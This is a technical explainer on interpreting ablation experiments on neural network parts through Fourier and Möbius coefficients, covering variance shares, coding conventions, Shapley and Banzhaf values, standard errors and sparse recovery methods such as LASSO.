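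Engineers who study computer simulations divide each variance component by the total variance and call the result a Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The variance shares calculated earlier for the three-head example are Sobol indices.

The total Sobol index of a part adds up the shares of all sets that contain it. For A this is 31% + 31% = 62%, and for C it is 8%. The index is also the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the state of every part except that one. If only A is unknown, its two possible outcomes differ by 4 when B is off and by 0 when B is on. The variances are then 4 and 0, which average 2, and dividing by the total variance of 3.25 gives 62% again. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards all of its parts. A part with a total index of zero has no effect in any pattern, so an analysis can safely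 ignore it.

### Why textbooks appear to disagree

The numbers for the same experiment can differ by factors of two and by sign. The table compares four conventions for the three-head example.

| Quantity | A | AB | In terms of F(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coefficient | −1 | −1 | F(T) |
| Regression coefficient, with +1 for on and −1 for off | 1 | −1 | (−1)^\|T\| F(T) |
| Factorial effect | 2 | −2 | 2(−1)^\|T\| F(T) |
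| Average gain or interaction | 2 | −4 | (−2)^\|T\| F(T) |

The regression coefficient is half the factorial effect because it measures the change in the outcome per unit of x, while switching a part on raises x by two units, from −1 to +1. Lu's *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) therefore defines the effects as twice the regression coefficients. *An aberration criterion for conditional models* (2019) omits the factor of two and writes the vector of treatment means as a matrix of ±1s times the vector of effects.

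The usual factorial convention defines an interaction as half the change in one part's effect when another part is switched on, but *A Primer for the Walsh Transform* (2023) uses the full change. For an experiment with two treatments, the primer's main effect is minus half the corresponding Walsh coefficient, but its interaction is the whole coefficient, which would be −4 for heads A and B.

The textbook chapter *Linear Models and Experimental Design* subtracts the outcome at a factor's high level from the outcome at its low level, the opposite of Box and Hunter. For A and B alone, with C off, its formula gives A a main effect of −2, even though switching A on raises the outcome. The variance shares are the same in all these conventions except average interactions, because squaring removes the signs and dividing by the total removes a common scale. The scale of an average interaction depends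 on the number of parts in it, so squaring without rescaling would give pairs too much weight.

### What the identity requires

Each part must have exactly two levels. If an experimenter could leave a head intact, set it to zero, or replace its output with an average, the head's component would take three values, which one coefficient and a sign could not describe. The Hoeffding decomposition would still exist.

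The switches must also be independent. Suppose an experimenter always ablates A and B together. The average outcome is then 4.5 with A on and 0.5 with A off, but B is on and off in the same runs, so no calculation can divide the difference of 4 between them.

Finally, all patterns must have equal weight. If each head stays on with probability 0.9, B is off only a tenth of the time, and A's average gain falls from 2 to 0.4. The Hoeffding decomposition still exists, but its components no longer match the equal-weight Fourier terms.

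Patterns can have equal weight even if they have different numbers of runs. Lu averages the outcomes within each pattern, then weights these averages equally. A regression on the ±1 variables and all their interactions produces exactly the same effects, even when the numbers of runs differ. *Debiased and Simultaneous Inference for Heterogeneous Factorial Effect Modifiers* (2026) also allows a randomised trial to assign some treatment combinations more often than others, provided that every combination has a known, positive probability.

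### How 0/1 coding changes the main effects

Regression software often codes "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. If a, b and c are the 0/1 variables for the three heads, a regression with all interaction terms gives

f = 4a + 4b + c − 4ab

The equation reproduces all eight outcomes, but the coefficient of a is 4 because it measures A's effect when B and C are both off. A's average effect over all patterns is 2. If we substitute x = 2a − 1 for each head in the ±1 version, the term x_A contributes 2a and the interaction term −x_A x_B contributes another 2a.

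With 0/1 coding, a researcher who calls the coefficient of 4 the "main effect" of A overstates A's average effect by a factor of two and misses that A adds nothing when B is on. If the regression leaves out the interaction, the coefficient becomes 2, so adding the interaction appears to double A's effect. With ±1 coding, the coefficient of A is 1 in both regressions because the columns are orthogonal. Subtracting 1/2 from each 0/1 variable before forming the products also solves the problem, giving coefficients of 2 for A and −4 for AB.

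The 0/1 coefficient is still useful for finding out what A does on its own. *An aberration criterion for conditional models* covers designs that define a factor's main effect separately at each level of another factor. Mistakes arise only when someone reads a conditional effect as an average effect.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports such a gap in an experiment on small language models. The five switches were changes to the model's design or training, and the outcome was prediction loss (lower is better). Adding a gate to the attention layers, and narrowing other layers to compensate, reduced the loss by 0.019 when none of the other changes was present. Averaged over the tested combinations, the gate raised the loss by 0.0018, which was within the margin of error.

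### Standard errors and replication

Treating the Fourier coefficients as ANOVA effects lets us calculate their standard errors. If the measured outcomes have independent errors with variance σ², each factorial effect estimated over N runs has variance 4σ²/N. F(T) is half the effect, so its variance is σ²/N. With eight runs and σ = 1 logit, the standard error of an effect is 0.71 logits. Head A's effect of 2 would be 2.8 standard errors from zero, while head C's effect of 1 would be only 1.4 and could easily be noise.

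The factorial design estimates each effect more precisely than ablating one head at a time. With single ablations, eight runs would allow two measurements each of the intact network and the three ablated networks. Averaging each pair and subtracting one average from another gives a variance of σ², twice that of the factorial effect. The factorial design uses every run to estimate every effect, and it also measures the interactions.

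Rerunning a trained network on the same text and pattern usually gives the same output, so a rerun does not count as a replicate. The relevant variation is between texts. If every pattern uses the same texts, the errors are correlated, and the formula 4σ²/N no longer applies. A researcher can instead compute F(T) for each text separately. Because the transform is linear, the average of these values is the coefficient of the averaged outcomes. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of the number of texts. A text that raises the outcome equally in all patterns affects only F(∅), so differences in overall difficulty do not obscure the effects.

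In *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, Du (2026) handled the same problem by resampling. Language models checked factual claims using documents from one of two search methods, and Du varied three arbitrary features of the answer format, such as the order of the options. Each claim appeared in all eight formats, so Du resampled whole claims instead of treating the formats as independent measurements. Du tested whether the format changed the measured advantage of one search method over the other in six combinations of dataset and model. The standard deviation of this advantage across formats is the square root of the sum of the squared non-empty coefficients. It did not reliably exceed 1.5 percentage points in any combination, but in five of the six the data were too noisy to rule out interactions of that size. In one combination the estimated standard deviation was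 2.5 points, nearly all of it due to interactions, but the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 5.7 points.

A coefficient whose true value is zero still has a positive square when it is estimated with noise, and on average this square equals the squared standard error. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from each squared coefficient before computing variance shares.

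### Tests and effect heredity

An ordinary test compares each effect with its standard error, but a full spectrum requires many such tests. Five heads have 31 non-empty subsets, so testing each at the 5% level would produce one or two false discoveries on average even if nothing had an effect. Du used intervals that covered 84 coefficients simultaneously, and Sengupta adjusted for 15 comparisons.

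Without replicates, the full model has as many coefficients as observations, so no observations are left for estimating the noise. Lenth's method, which Sengupta tried first, estimates the noise from the spread of the effects themselves and assumes that most true effects are zero. It gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. Repeating the runs with a second random seed gave 0.0036, and with this smaller estimate Sengupta found a fourth useful change and several interactions that the first analysis had missed. Many of the effects were real, so Lenth's method had counted them as noise. The same could happen with an ablation spectrum in which many heads matter. Sengupta tested only half of the 32 combinations, so each measured effect also includes a higher-order one, and repeating the runs cannot separate them.

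Experimenters often expect higher-order interactions to be small. Box and Hunter justified this by arguing that responses usually change smoothly with continuous variables and that different versions of a qualitative factor often behave similarly. They recommended assuming this tentatively and checking it as results come in. Setting a head's output to zero is not a small change in a continuous variable, so their argument only weakly supports the same assumption about ablations.

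Under the strong form of the related effect-heredity principle, an interaction between two factors is likely to matter only if both have main effects. Under the weak form, at least one must have a main effect. The AB interaction in the example satisfies the strong form. There are 4,560 pairs among 96 heads, but if only ten heads have main effects, the strong form leaves 45 pairs to examine.

Heredity is an empirical regularity, and exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose two heads write errors that cancel each other in the residual stream, so the outcome is 4 when both are on or both are off and 0 when only one is on. Each head has a main effect of zero, but their interaction is 4. A search that looked only for interactions among heads with main effects would miss this pair.

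## How do Fourier coefficients relate to Möbius coefficients?

The coefficients in the 0/1 regression equation for the three-head example, f = 4a + 4b + c − 4ab, are called Möbius coefficients. Each one measures what a set of parts adds when every other part is off, while a Fourier coefficient averages over all states of the other parts. Exact formulas convert between the two. The two kinds differ in which functions they can describe with few terms and in how strongly measurement error affects them.

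### Möbius coefficients as AND terms

The Möbius coefficient I(S) is the outcome for the set S minus everything that its smaller subsets already account for:

I(S) = f(S) − Σ_{R⊊S} I(R)

The calculation starts with the empty set, where I(∅) = f(∅) = 0 in the example, and moves to larger sets. The single heads get I(A) = 4, I(B) = 4 and I(C) = 1. A and B together yield 4, but their individual coefficients add up to 8, so I(AB) = −4. A and C together yield 5, which equals 4 + 1, so I(AC) = 0, and I(BC) = 0 for the same reason. All three heads yield 5, and the coefficients so far add up to 4 + 4 + 1 − 4 = 5, so I(ABC) = 0. Economists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's 1958 work on bargaining among groups of players.

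Inclusion–exclusion gives the same coefficient directly from the outcomes:

I(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|R|) f(R)

For two heads this is f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(∅), the measure of redundancy and synergy, with all other parts off. To check the formula, add up I(R) over all subsets R of S. The outcome f(Q) then appears once for every R that contains Q and lies inside S. If Q is smaller than S, pick a part of S that is not in Q. Adding this part to R or removing it reverses the sign, so the appearances cancel in pairs and only f(S) remains. Hence

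f(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} I(R)

We predict the outcome of a pattern by adding the coefficients I(R) of all the sets R that it keeps in full. A product of 0/1 variables such as ab is their logical AND, because it equals 1 only if every variable is 1. I(R) is therefore the weight of the AND term for R.

### Converting between the two

The parity function of T is a product with one factor, 1 − 2a_i, for each part i in T, where a_i is 1 if the part is on and 0 if it is off. For A and B, multiplying out gives (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 1 − 2a − 2b + 4ab. In general, every subset S of T contributes its AND term with the weight (−2)^|S|. Substituting this into the inverse Fourier transform and collecting the terms for each S gives

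I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} F(T)

For the opposite direction, we write each 0/1 variable as (1 − x_i)/2, where x_i is the parity function of part i alone, and multiply out the AND terms:

F(T) = (−1)^|T| Σ_{S⊇T} I(S) / 2^|S|

In the example, I(A) = −2 × (F(A) + F(AB)) = −2 × (−1 − 1) = 4, and I(AB) = 4 × F(AB) = −4. Converting back to Fourier coefficients gives F(A) = −(4/2 − 4/4) = −1 and F(∅) = 4/2 + 4/2 + 1/2 − 4/4 = 3.5.

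Both sums run over the sets that contain the given set. No larger set contains the set of all n parts, so its Fourier and Möbius coefficients differ only by a factor of (−2)^n.

### One background or all of them

A background of S is a choice of which parts outside S are on and which are off. In each background, we can calculate the interaction among the parts of S by adding and subtracting outcomes as in the inclusion–exclusion formula. I(S) is the interaction when all the parts outside S are off. The average interaction over all backgrounds is (−2)^|S| F(S), which is called the Banzhaf interaction index. For head A, I(S) is 4 and the Banzhaf index is 2.

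The two differ because of larger AND terms. If T contains S, the AND term for T affects the interaction among the parts of S only in backgrounds that keep the rest of T, which are a fraction 1/2^(|T|−|S|) of all backgrounds. The average interaction is therefore the sum of I(T)/2^(|T|−|S|) over all T that contain S. For A, this is 4 − 4/2 = 2.

Some interaction measures that start from a single background combine several Möbius coefficients. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied the output format, persona and urgency of prompts for 164 programming problems in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. They defined the three-way interaction as the result with all three constraints minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. The largest was −12.2 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini. This quantity is the sum of the three pair coefficients and the three-way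 coefficient, so it does not show whether the loss requires all three constraints. Applied to heads A, B and C, the same formula gives 5 − (0 + 4 + 4 + 1) = −4, although I(ABC) is zero and the whole discrepancy comes from the interaction between A and B.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

For single parts, the Banzhaf interaction index is the Banzhaf value, which is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The better-known Shapley value instead averages over all orders in which the parts can be switched on one at a time, starting with all parts off. A part's Shapley value is the average change in f when that part is switched on. The Shapley values always add up to f(all parts) − f(∅).

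*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) expresses the Shapley and Banzhaf values in terms of Möbius coefficients. The Shapley value divides the coefficient I(S) of each AND term equally among the parts in S, so part i receives the sum of I(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain it. The Banzhaf value uses the weight 1/2^(|S|−1) instead of 1/|S|. The two weights are equal for sets of one or two parts and differ for larger sets.

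The Shapley value also has a short Fourier formula. The parity function of a set R with r parts equals 1 when all parts are off and (−1)^r when all are on. All parts of R play the same role in it, so they share the change, (−1)^r − 1, equally. Each part gets −2/r if r is odd and nothing if r is even. Since f is a weighted sum of parity functions, and the Shapley value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the Shapley values,

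Shapley(i) = −2 Σ F(R)/|R|, over all R of odd size that contain i

In the example, the only odd-sized sets with nonzero coefficients are the single heads, so the Shapley values are also 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5. The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ in the network that succeeds when at least two of its three heads are on. Each single-head coefficient is −0.25 and the three-way coefficient is 0.25, so each head has a Banzhaf value of 0.5 but a Shapley value of −2 × (−0.25 + 0.25/3) = 1/3. The Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between success and failure, while the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5.

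Some published tables contain errors in these formulas, so they are worth checking before use. Butler and colleagues print a factor of −2 for every Banzhaf interaction, but it is right only for single parts. A summary table in *SPEX* omits the factor of −2 from the Shapley formula, which would give A, B and C the values −1, −1 and −0.5 and make three helpful heads look harmful. The appendix of *SPEX* derives both formulas correctly.

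### Choosing the anchor

Möbius coefficients depend on a reference pattern, or anchor. The definition above uses the fully ablated network, but an experimenter who ablates one or two heads at a time starts from the intact one. To move the anchor there, let a′, b′ and c′ be 1 when the head is off and 0 when it is on. The example becomes

f = 5 − c′ − 4a′b′

The coefficients of A and B are now 0, the coefficient of C is −1 and the coefficient of the pair is −4. The single-head coefficients are simply the results of the three single ablations. The pair coefficient is the additional change from ablating A and B together. Writing J(S) for the coefficients anchored at the intact network, the conversion is

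J(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T⊇S} (−1)^|T| F(T)

For A this gives −2 × (1 − 1) = 0. The table compares the descriptions.

| Set | Fourier F | Average interaction (−2)^\|S\| F | Möbius I, anchored at all off | Möbius J, anchored at all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The pair coefficient is the same from both anchors here because C does not affect how A and B interact. In the network that needs two of its three heads, the coefficient is +1 when the anchor is all heads off and −1 when it is all heads on. A report of a Möbius interaction is therefore incomplete unless it states the anchor.

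Notation can cause the same problem. If S stands for the parts removed instead of the parts kept, the formula for I(S) gives the coefficients anchored at the intact network. Someone who applies the formula to a published spectrum that uses the other convention will get valid numbers but misinterpret them.

### The same choice in genetics

Geneticists faced this choice when they measured epistasis, the dependence of a mutation's effect on other mutations. Biochemists usually measure interactions relative to the wild type, the natural version of a protein, which corresponds to anchoring at the intact network. Others average over all combinations of the remaining mutations. This gives (−2)^|S| F(S) if S now stands for the unmutated positions, except that the sign may differ when |S| is odd. *The context-dependence of mutations* derives both versions from the Walsh–Hadamard transform. It compares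 the wild-type version to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near one point, and the averaged version to a Fourier expansion, which describes it everywhere.

In the protein domain discussed earlier, a mutation's effect in the wild type differed widely from its average effect over backgrounds. Mutating the molecule that the protein binds weakened binding when everything else was wild type, raising the binding free energy by 2.22 kcal/mol. With one of the protein's own positions also mutated, the same change lowered the energy by 1.54 kcal/mol. Its average effect over all four backgrounds was −0.41 kcal/mol. The three-way interaction was 1.67 kcal/mol by either measure because no background remained to average over.

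*The context-dependence of mutations* favours averaging over backgrounds because an average effect is more likely to carry over to related proteins. In its second example, a potassium channel with four mutations, the mean size of the wild-type interactions rises with order, from 6.9 for single mutations to 19.1 for all four. After averaging, the four-way term is still 19.1, but the mean size at each lower order falls to 2.0 or less. The paper concludes that the four-way term dominates and that the four positions act as a unit.

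That conclusion depends partly on the scale. An average interaction among k mutations is 2^k times as large as the corresponding Fourier coefficient, which makes high-order interactions look larger relative to low-order ones. Converting the published values to Fourier coefficients and squaring them gives variance shares of 52% for single mutations, 24% for pairs, 5% for triples and 19% for the four-way term. One mutation accounts for 41%. The four-way interaction is still substantial, but lower-order effects account for most of the variation between the 16 versions of the channel.

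The paper also raises an objection to its preferred method. With many mutations, most combinations produce a protein that does not work, and an average over broken proteins may reveal little about working ones. Switching off half of a network's heads could cause the same problem. One compromise in the paper is to average only over backgrounds with a limited number of mutations. If we allow at most two ablations in the three-head example, head A's average gain covers the backgrounds BC, B and C but not the empty one. This average is (0 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.33, between the intact value of 0 and the full average of 2.

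### Which functions have few terms?

The number of nonzero coefficients in each expansion depends on how the parts work together. If the outcome is 1 when all k parts are on and 0 otherwise, it is an AND function, which has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient of 1 but 2^k Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/2^k. A parity function of k parts has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, and multiplying out its factors gives 2^k Möbius coefficients, the largest of which has size 2^k.

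A redundant group is an OR, because the outcome is 1 if any of its parts is on. The outcome is 0 only when all k parts are off, so it equals 1 minus the product of their "off" variables. This expansion, which is anchored at the intact network, has only one term besides the constant, while the expansion anchored at the fully ablated network has a coefficient of +1 or −1 for every non-empty subset of the parts.

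| Outcome function of k parts | Möbius, anchored at all off | Möbius, anchored at all on | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 2^k | 2^k |
| OR | 2^k − 1 | 2 | 2^k |
| Parity | 2^k | 2^k | 1 |

A network in which ten heads can replace each other therefore needs 1,023 Möbius coefficients from one anchor and two from the other. Butler and colleagues also list a conversion to OR terms, in which the weight of a non-empty set is −J(S). The example then becomes c + 4(a OR b), which describes the network more plainly than the other forms do. A network with both necessary and redundant groups may need both AND and OR terms. Additive effects need few terms in every form.

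A count of nonzero coefficients can be misleading, since a large Möbius coefficient may hardly affect the outcomes. An AND term for ten heads is active in one of 1,024 patterns, so with a weight of 4 its variance is only about 0.016. Its 1,024 Fourier coefficients are all tiny, and dropping all but the constant adds almost no error over random patterns.

Removing a Möbius term, unlike removing a Fourier term, changes the best values of the remaining coefficients, because AND terms are not orthogonal. If we drop the AB term from the example and leave the rest unchanged, 4a + 4b + c is wrong by 4 whenever A and B are both on. Its mean squared error of 4 exceeds the variance of 3.25, so R² is −0.23, worse than predicting the mean every time. The best additive equation is 1 + 2a + 2b + c, which has the R² of 0.69 found earlier. To get the best approximation in AND form with sets of at most ℓ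 parts, we use the earlier conversion formula for I(S) but include only Fourier coefficients of sets up to that size. The resulting coefficients are the Faith-Banzhaf interaction index.

Fits of this kind provide evidence that trained models need few AND terms. *Learning to Understand* (Kang et al.) studied a breast-cancer classifier, a sentiment classifier and a multiple-choice question-answering model, each with roughly 20 inputs and therefore about a million possible terms. Adding AND terms in order of size and refitting the weights gave an R² close to 1 with a few thousand terms. Because the weights were refitted, this is evidence that a compact approximation exists, but it does not show that the original Möbius coefficients of the omitted terms are near zero.

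### How noise affects the coefficients

Suppose every measured outcome has an independent error with variance σ². I(S) is a sum of 2^|S| outcomes, each with weight +1 or −1, so its variance is 2^|S| σ². The variance of F(T) is σ²/2^n. The standard error of a Möbius coefficient for ten parts is 32 times that of a single outcome.

Part of the gap between these formulas is only a difference in scale. A fairer comparison is between I(S) and the average interaction (−2)^|S| F(S), whose variance is 4^|S| σ²/2^n. With three heads and σ = 1 logit, the standard errors are:

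| Set size | Möbius coefficient | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Averaging has no advantage for the full set, which has only one background. For smaller sets, the advantage grows with the total number of parts. With 20 parts, a ten-part Möbius coefficient has a standard error of 32, while the average interaction has a standard error of 1. The protein measurements show the same pattern. The errors of the wild-type terms are 0.07–0.15 kcal/mol for single mutations, 0.16–0.19 for pairs and 0.25 for the triple, while those of the averaged terms are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.25.

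Averaging is precise because the factorial design reuses every run. If an experimenter spent all 2^n runs on the 2^|S| patterns that determine I(S), using new texts each time, I(S) would be as precise as the average interaction, but those runs would measure nothing outside S. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* calculates both I(S) and the average interaction for all 2^16 combinations of 16 mutations in an RNA molecule. If all its measurements had equal errors, a 16-way interaction would have a standard error 256 times that of one measurement, whichever way it is calculated.

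### A sparse Möbius algorithm

Measuring all 2^n patterns is wasteful when only a few coefficients are nonzero. *Learning to Understand* describes an algorithm that finds the nonzero coefficients from far fewer patterns, provided they are few and scattered at random among the sets. The algorithm varies a small group of parts while keeping all the others on, then calculates the Möbius transform of the resulting smaller table of outcomes.

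Suppose we vary A and C and keep B on. The outcomes are f(B) = 4, f(AB) = 4, f(BC) = 5 and f(ABC) = 5, and their Möbius transform is 4, 0, 1 and 0. Since B never changes, each number merges two of the original coefficients, one for a set without B and one for the same set with B added:

- 4 = I(∅) + I(B)
- 0 = I(A) + I(AB)
- 1 = I(C) + I(BC)
- 0 = I(AC) + I(ABC)

To separate them, the algorithm repeats the measurements with one more part always off. With B off, every set that contains B drops out, and the transform becomes 0, 4, 1 and 0. The first sum fell from 4 to 0, so it came from a set that contains B, which must be B itself. The third sum did not change, so it belongs to C alone. Repeating this for each part identifies the whole set behind any sum that has only one nonzero coefficient. The second sum changed from 0 to 4, which no single coefficient could do, so it must contain at least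 two nonzero coefficients.

Varying a different set of parts can separate the coefficients in such a sum. If we vary B and C and keep A on, the same steps isolate I(A) = 4. Subtracting this from the sum I(A) + I(AB) = 0 leaves I(AB) = −4. The algorithm keeps subtracting known coefficients, a step called peeling, until it can't separate any more sums. Three heads have too few patterns for this to reduce the number of measurements, and even a six-word sentence in the paper needs 56 measurements instead of 64.

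The fraction of patterns that must be measured shrinks quickly as n grows. For K nonzero coefficients, the number of measurements grows in proportion to Kn, as long as K grows no faster than about 2^(n/3). If no set with a nonzero coefficient has more than t parts, the number grows as Kt log n. This second version draws on group testing, which began in the 1940s as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples. Switching off many parts at once and checking whether a term disappears is the same kind of pooled test. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, Kang and colleagues recovered every coefficient from about 10^−294 percent of the possible patterns.

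These guarantees assume that the nonzero sets are unrelated to each other, though the paper acknowledges that words with strong pair interactions are likely to appear together in larger interactions. A more serious limitation is that the theorem for noisy data adds errors of fixed variance to the coefficients of the small tables, not to the measured outcomes. If the outcomes have errors, the coefficient for k of the varied parts has 2^k times their variance, which the theorem doesn't account for.

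Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that the algorithm fails in practice for this reason. Besides random measurement error, small interactions that a sparse description leaves out also act as noise, even if the network gives the same output every time. *SPEX* therefore searches for Fourier coefficients, using its own designed patterns. For problems small enough to list all candidate sets, Kang and colleagues also found that regression on parity functions typically reproduced outcomes better than regression on AND terms.

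### Turning a Fourier fit into AND terms

AND terms are nevertheless easier to read. *Learning to Understand* explains a sentiment classifier's response to the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative coefficient, but their pair has a strongly positive one, as expected of a double negative. The coefficients add up to a sentiment of +0.98. Deleting "never" removes every term that contains it, and the remaining terms add up to −0.96. In a Fourier description, deleting "never" would instead flip the sign of every term whose set contains it, and the reader would have to add up the whole list again.

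*SPEX* keeps both advantages by fitting Fourier coefficients first and then converting the fitted function to AND terms. This reduces noise because the fit sets most coefficients to zero. Converting a full spectrum with a noisy estimate of every coefficient would give I(S) the same variance as a direct calculation, 2^|S| σ². If the fit retains m coefficients for sets that contain S, and each has a variance of about σ²/N from N random patterns, I(S) has a variance of about 4^|S| m σ²/N. For a pair with ten such coefficients and 10,000 patterns, the standard error is about 0.13σ instead of 2σ.

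This precision depends on whether it was right to discard the other coefficients. I(S) concerns patterns in which almost every part is off, and random sampling almost never produces them. With 20 parts, only 211 of the 1,048,576 patterns keep two parts or fewer. A fit could therefore be wrong about all 211 and still have an R² close to 1 over random patterns. The same is true of the 211 patterns that remove two parts or fewer from the intact network. Anyone who reports AND terms from a Fourier fit should measure some patterns near the chosen anchor directly and compare the results with the fit's predictions.

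## How can designed ablation patterns recover a large spectrum?

For the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation outcome is a function with 2^96 Fourier coefficients. Testing 10,000 ablation patterns gives only 10,000 equations, which infinitely many spectra satisfy, so recovering the right one requires an assumption about the spectrum. The usual assumption is that it is sparse, meaning a few coefficients carry almost all the variance, and that it has low degree, meaning those coefficients belong to small sets of heads.

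Sparsity and low degree do not imply each other. If the spectrum consisted of equally small coefficients on all 4,560 pairs of the 96 heads, it would have degree 2 but would not be sparse. The parity function of all 96 heads is sparse, with a single nonzero coefficient, but has degree 96.

### Why expect low degree?

Research on average sensitivity provides theoretical support for low degree. For each pattern, we square the change in outcome from flipping each switch on its own, add up the squares and divide by 4. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all patterns. If the outcomes are +1 and −1, it is the average number of switches that would change the outcome if flipped on their own.

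Average sensitivity has a simple Fourier formula. Flipping switch i reverses the sign of every term whose set contains i and leaves the other terms alone. The change in the outcome is therefore twice the sum of those terms, and its average square is four times the sum of their squared coefficients. Dividing by 4 and adding over all switches counts each set once for every part in it:

Average sensitivity = Σ_T |T| F(T)²

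In the three-head example, this is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 2 × 1 = 4.25. Dividing by the variance of 3.25 gives 1.31, the average degree weighted by each set's variance.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied transformers that read n bits and output one number. The parity of all n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Average sensitivity grows in proportion to √n for the majority function and is 1 for a function that copies the first bit. They proved that a transformer with high average sensitivity must be brittle. On long enough inputs, even after a tiny random change to its weights, the expected squared change in its output is at least its average sensitivity divided by 2n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. The bound doubles for outputs of +1 and −1, so it is close to 1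 for parity but approaches zero for majority as inputs get longer.

Such brittle solutions are hard to find and keep during training, which would explain why transformers learn parity so badly. Consistent with this explanation, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and found that brittleness rose steadily with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority and for copying the first bit. They also trained transformers on partial truth tables of random 10-bit functions. When the models filled in the rest, the resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals.

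The theorem only weakly supports the assumption that ablation researchers need. It describes the limit of very long inputs, covers only encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other), and concerns the shape of the loss around a solution rather than the course of training. It also doesn't rule out functions of fairly high degree, such as the majority function of 100 bits, which has an average sensitivity of about 8. Average sensitivity is also the same whether the variance at each degree is in one coefficient or spread over thousands.

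According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow no faster than about √n, apart from logarithmic factors, but a four-layer transformer can compute parity. Low sensitivity in deeper networks must therefore come from training, not from a limit on what they can express. This bias toward low sensitivity applies to answers that a model produces in one step. Writing out intermediate results makes parity much easier to learn, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025).

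### Why expect few interactions?

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) addresses sparsity directly, though for Möbius coefficients instead of Fourier coefficients. The switches are parts of the input, such as words, and the anchor is the fully masked input. The proof requires three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M inputs.
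- The average output rises, or at least does not fall, as more inputs stay unmasked.
- The average output does not collapse under masking. With m′ inputs unmasked, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m unmasked, for some constant p and every m′ ≤ m.

The second and third conditions limit how fast the average output can change with the number of unmasked inputs. That average depends on the Möbius coefficients only through their sum at each size, so the conditions also limit these sums. If a sum is small, only a few coefficients of that size can exceed a given threshold, unless positive and negative ones cancel. The resulting bound on their number grows roughly as n^(p+δ) divided by the share of the coefficients' total magnitude that survives cancellation, where δ is a correction term. The bound is therefore very loose when nearly everything cancels.

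Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences and masking ten words in each. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was about 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible interactions among ten words, an average of about 29 in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B exceeded 5% of the largest one. The theoretical bounds were 198, 293 and 184, in the same order. Sentences that violated the second condition had more large interactions, but still averaged only 43 to 80.

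The proof does not show that the degree is low, because its first condition assumes this, but the measured high-order interactions in the three models were close to zero. The 5% threshold could also exclude hundreds of coefficients that are each just below it but together have a considerable effect.

If only a few Möbius coefficients are nonzero and they belong to small sets, the Fourier spectrum is also sparse, because an AND term for k parts has 2^k Fourier coefficients, one for each subset of those parts. Fifty AND terms with at most three parts each therefore produce at most 400 nonzero Fourier coefficients, none above degree 3.

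Ren and colleagues also list cases in which sparsity fails. Random noise in the outputs makes nearly every Möbius coefficient nonzero. Sparsity also fails when a task depends on the parity of all the inputs, or on an OR among many inputs, such as recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches. Redundant heads also form an OR, so this last exception may be common in ablation experiments. Neither theory covers internal parts such as heads, so sparsity has to be tested for them.

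### Regression over all small sets

The simplest way to use the assumption is to choose a maximum degree d, list every set of up to d parts, and estimate all their coefficients with a LASSO. A LASSO is a regression with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients. It minimises

Σ_S (f(S) − Σ_{|T|≤d} (−1)^|S∩T| F̂(T))² + λ Σ_{|T|≤d} |F̂(T)|

Here S runs over the tested patterns, F̂(T) is the estimate of F(T), and λ controls the strength of the penalty. A larger λ makes more coefficients exactly zero.

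In the three-head example, suppose we test all eight patterns, average the squared errors instead of adding them, and leave the constant term out of the penalty. With λ = 1, every other coefficient moves half a unit towards zero. F(A), F(B) and F(AB) shrink from −1 to −0.5, and F(C), which was −0.5, becomes zero. The LASSO selects the three largest coefficients but estimates them at half their true size. A common remedy is to refit the surviving coefficients without the penalty.

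A LASSO can recover the spectrum from far fewer patterns than candidate sets, provided the patterns are random enough and the spectrum is sparse. The number of patterns required grows roughly with the number of large coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. This is the principle of compressed sensing, which researchers have also applied to attention heads. The difficulty is that the list of candidates grows as n^d.

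| Maximum degree | Candidate sets, 96 parts | Candidate sets, 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,657 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 147,537 | 167 million |
| 4 | 3.5 million | 42 billion |
| 5 | 65 million | 8.3 trillion |

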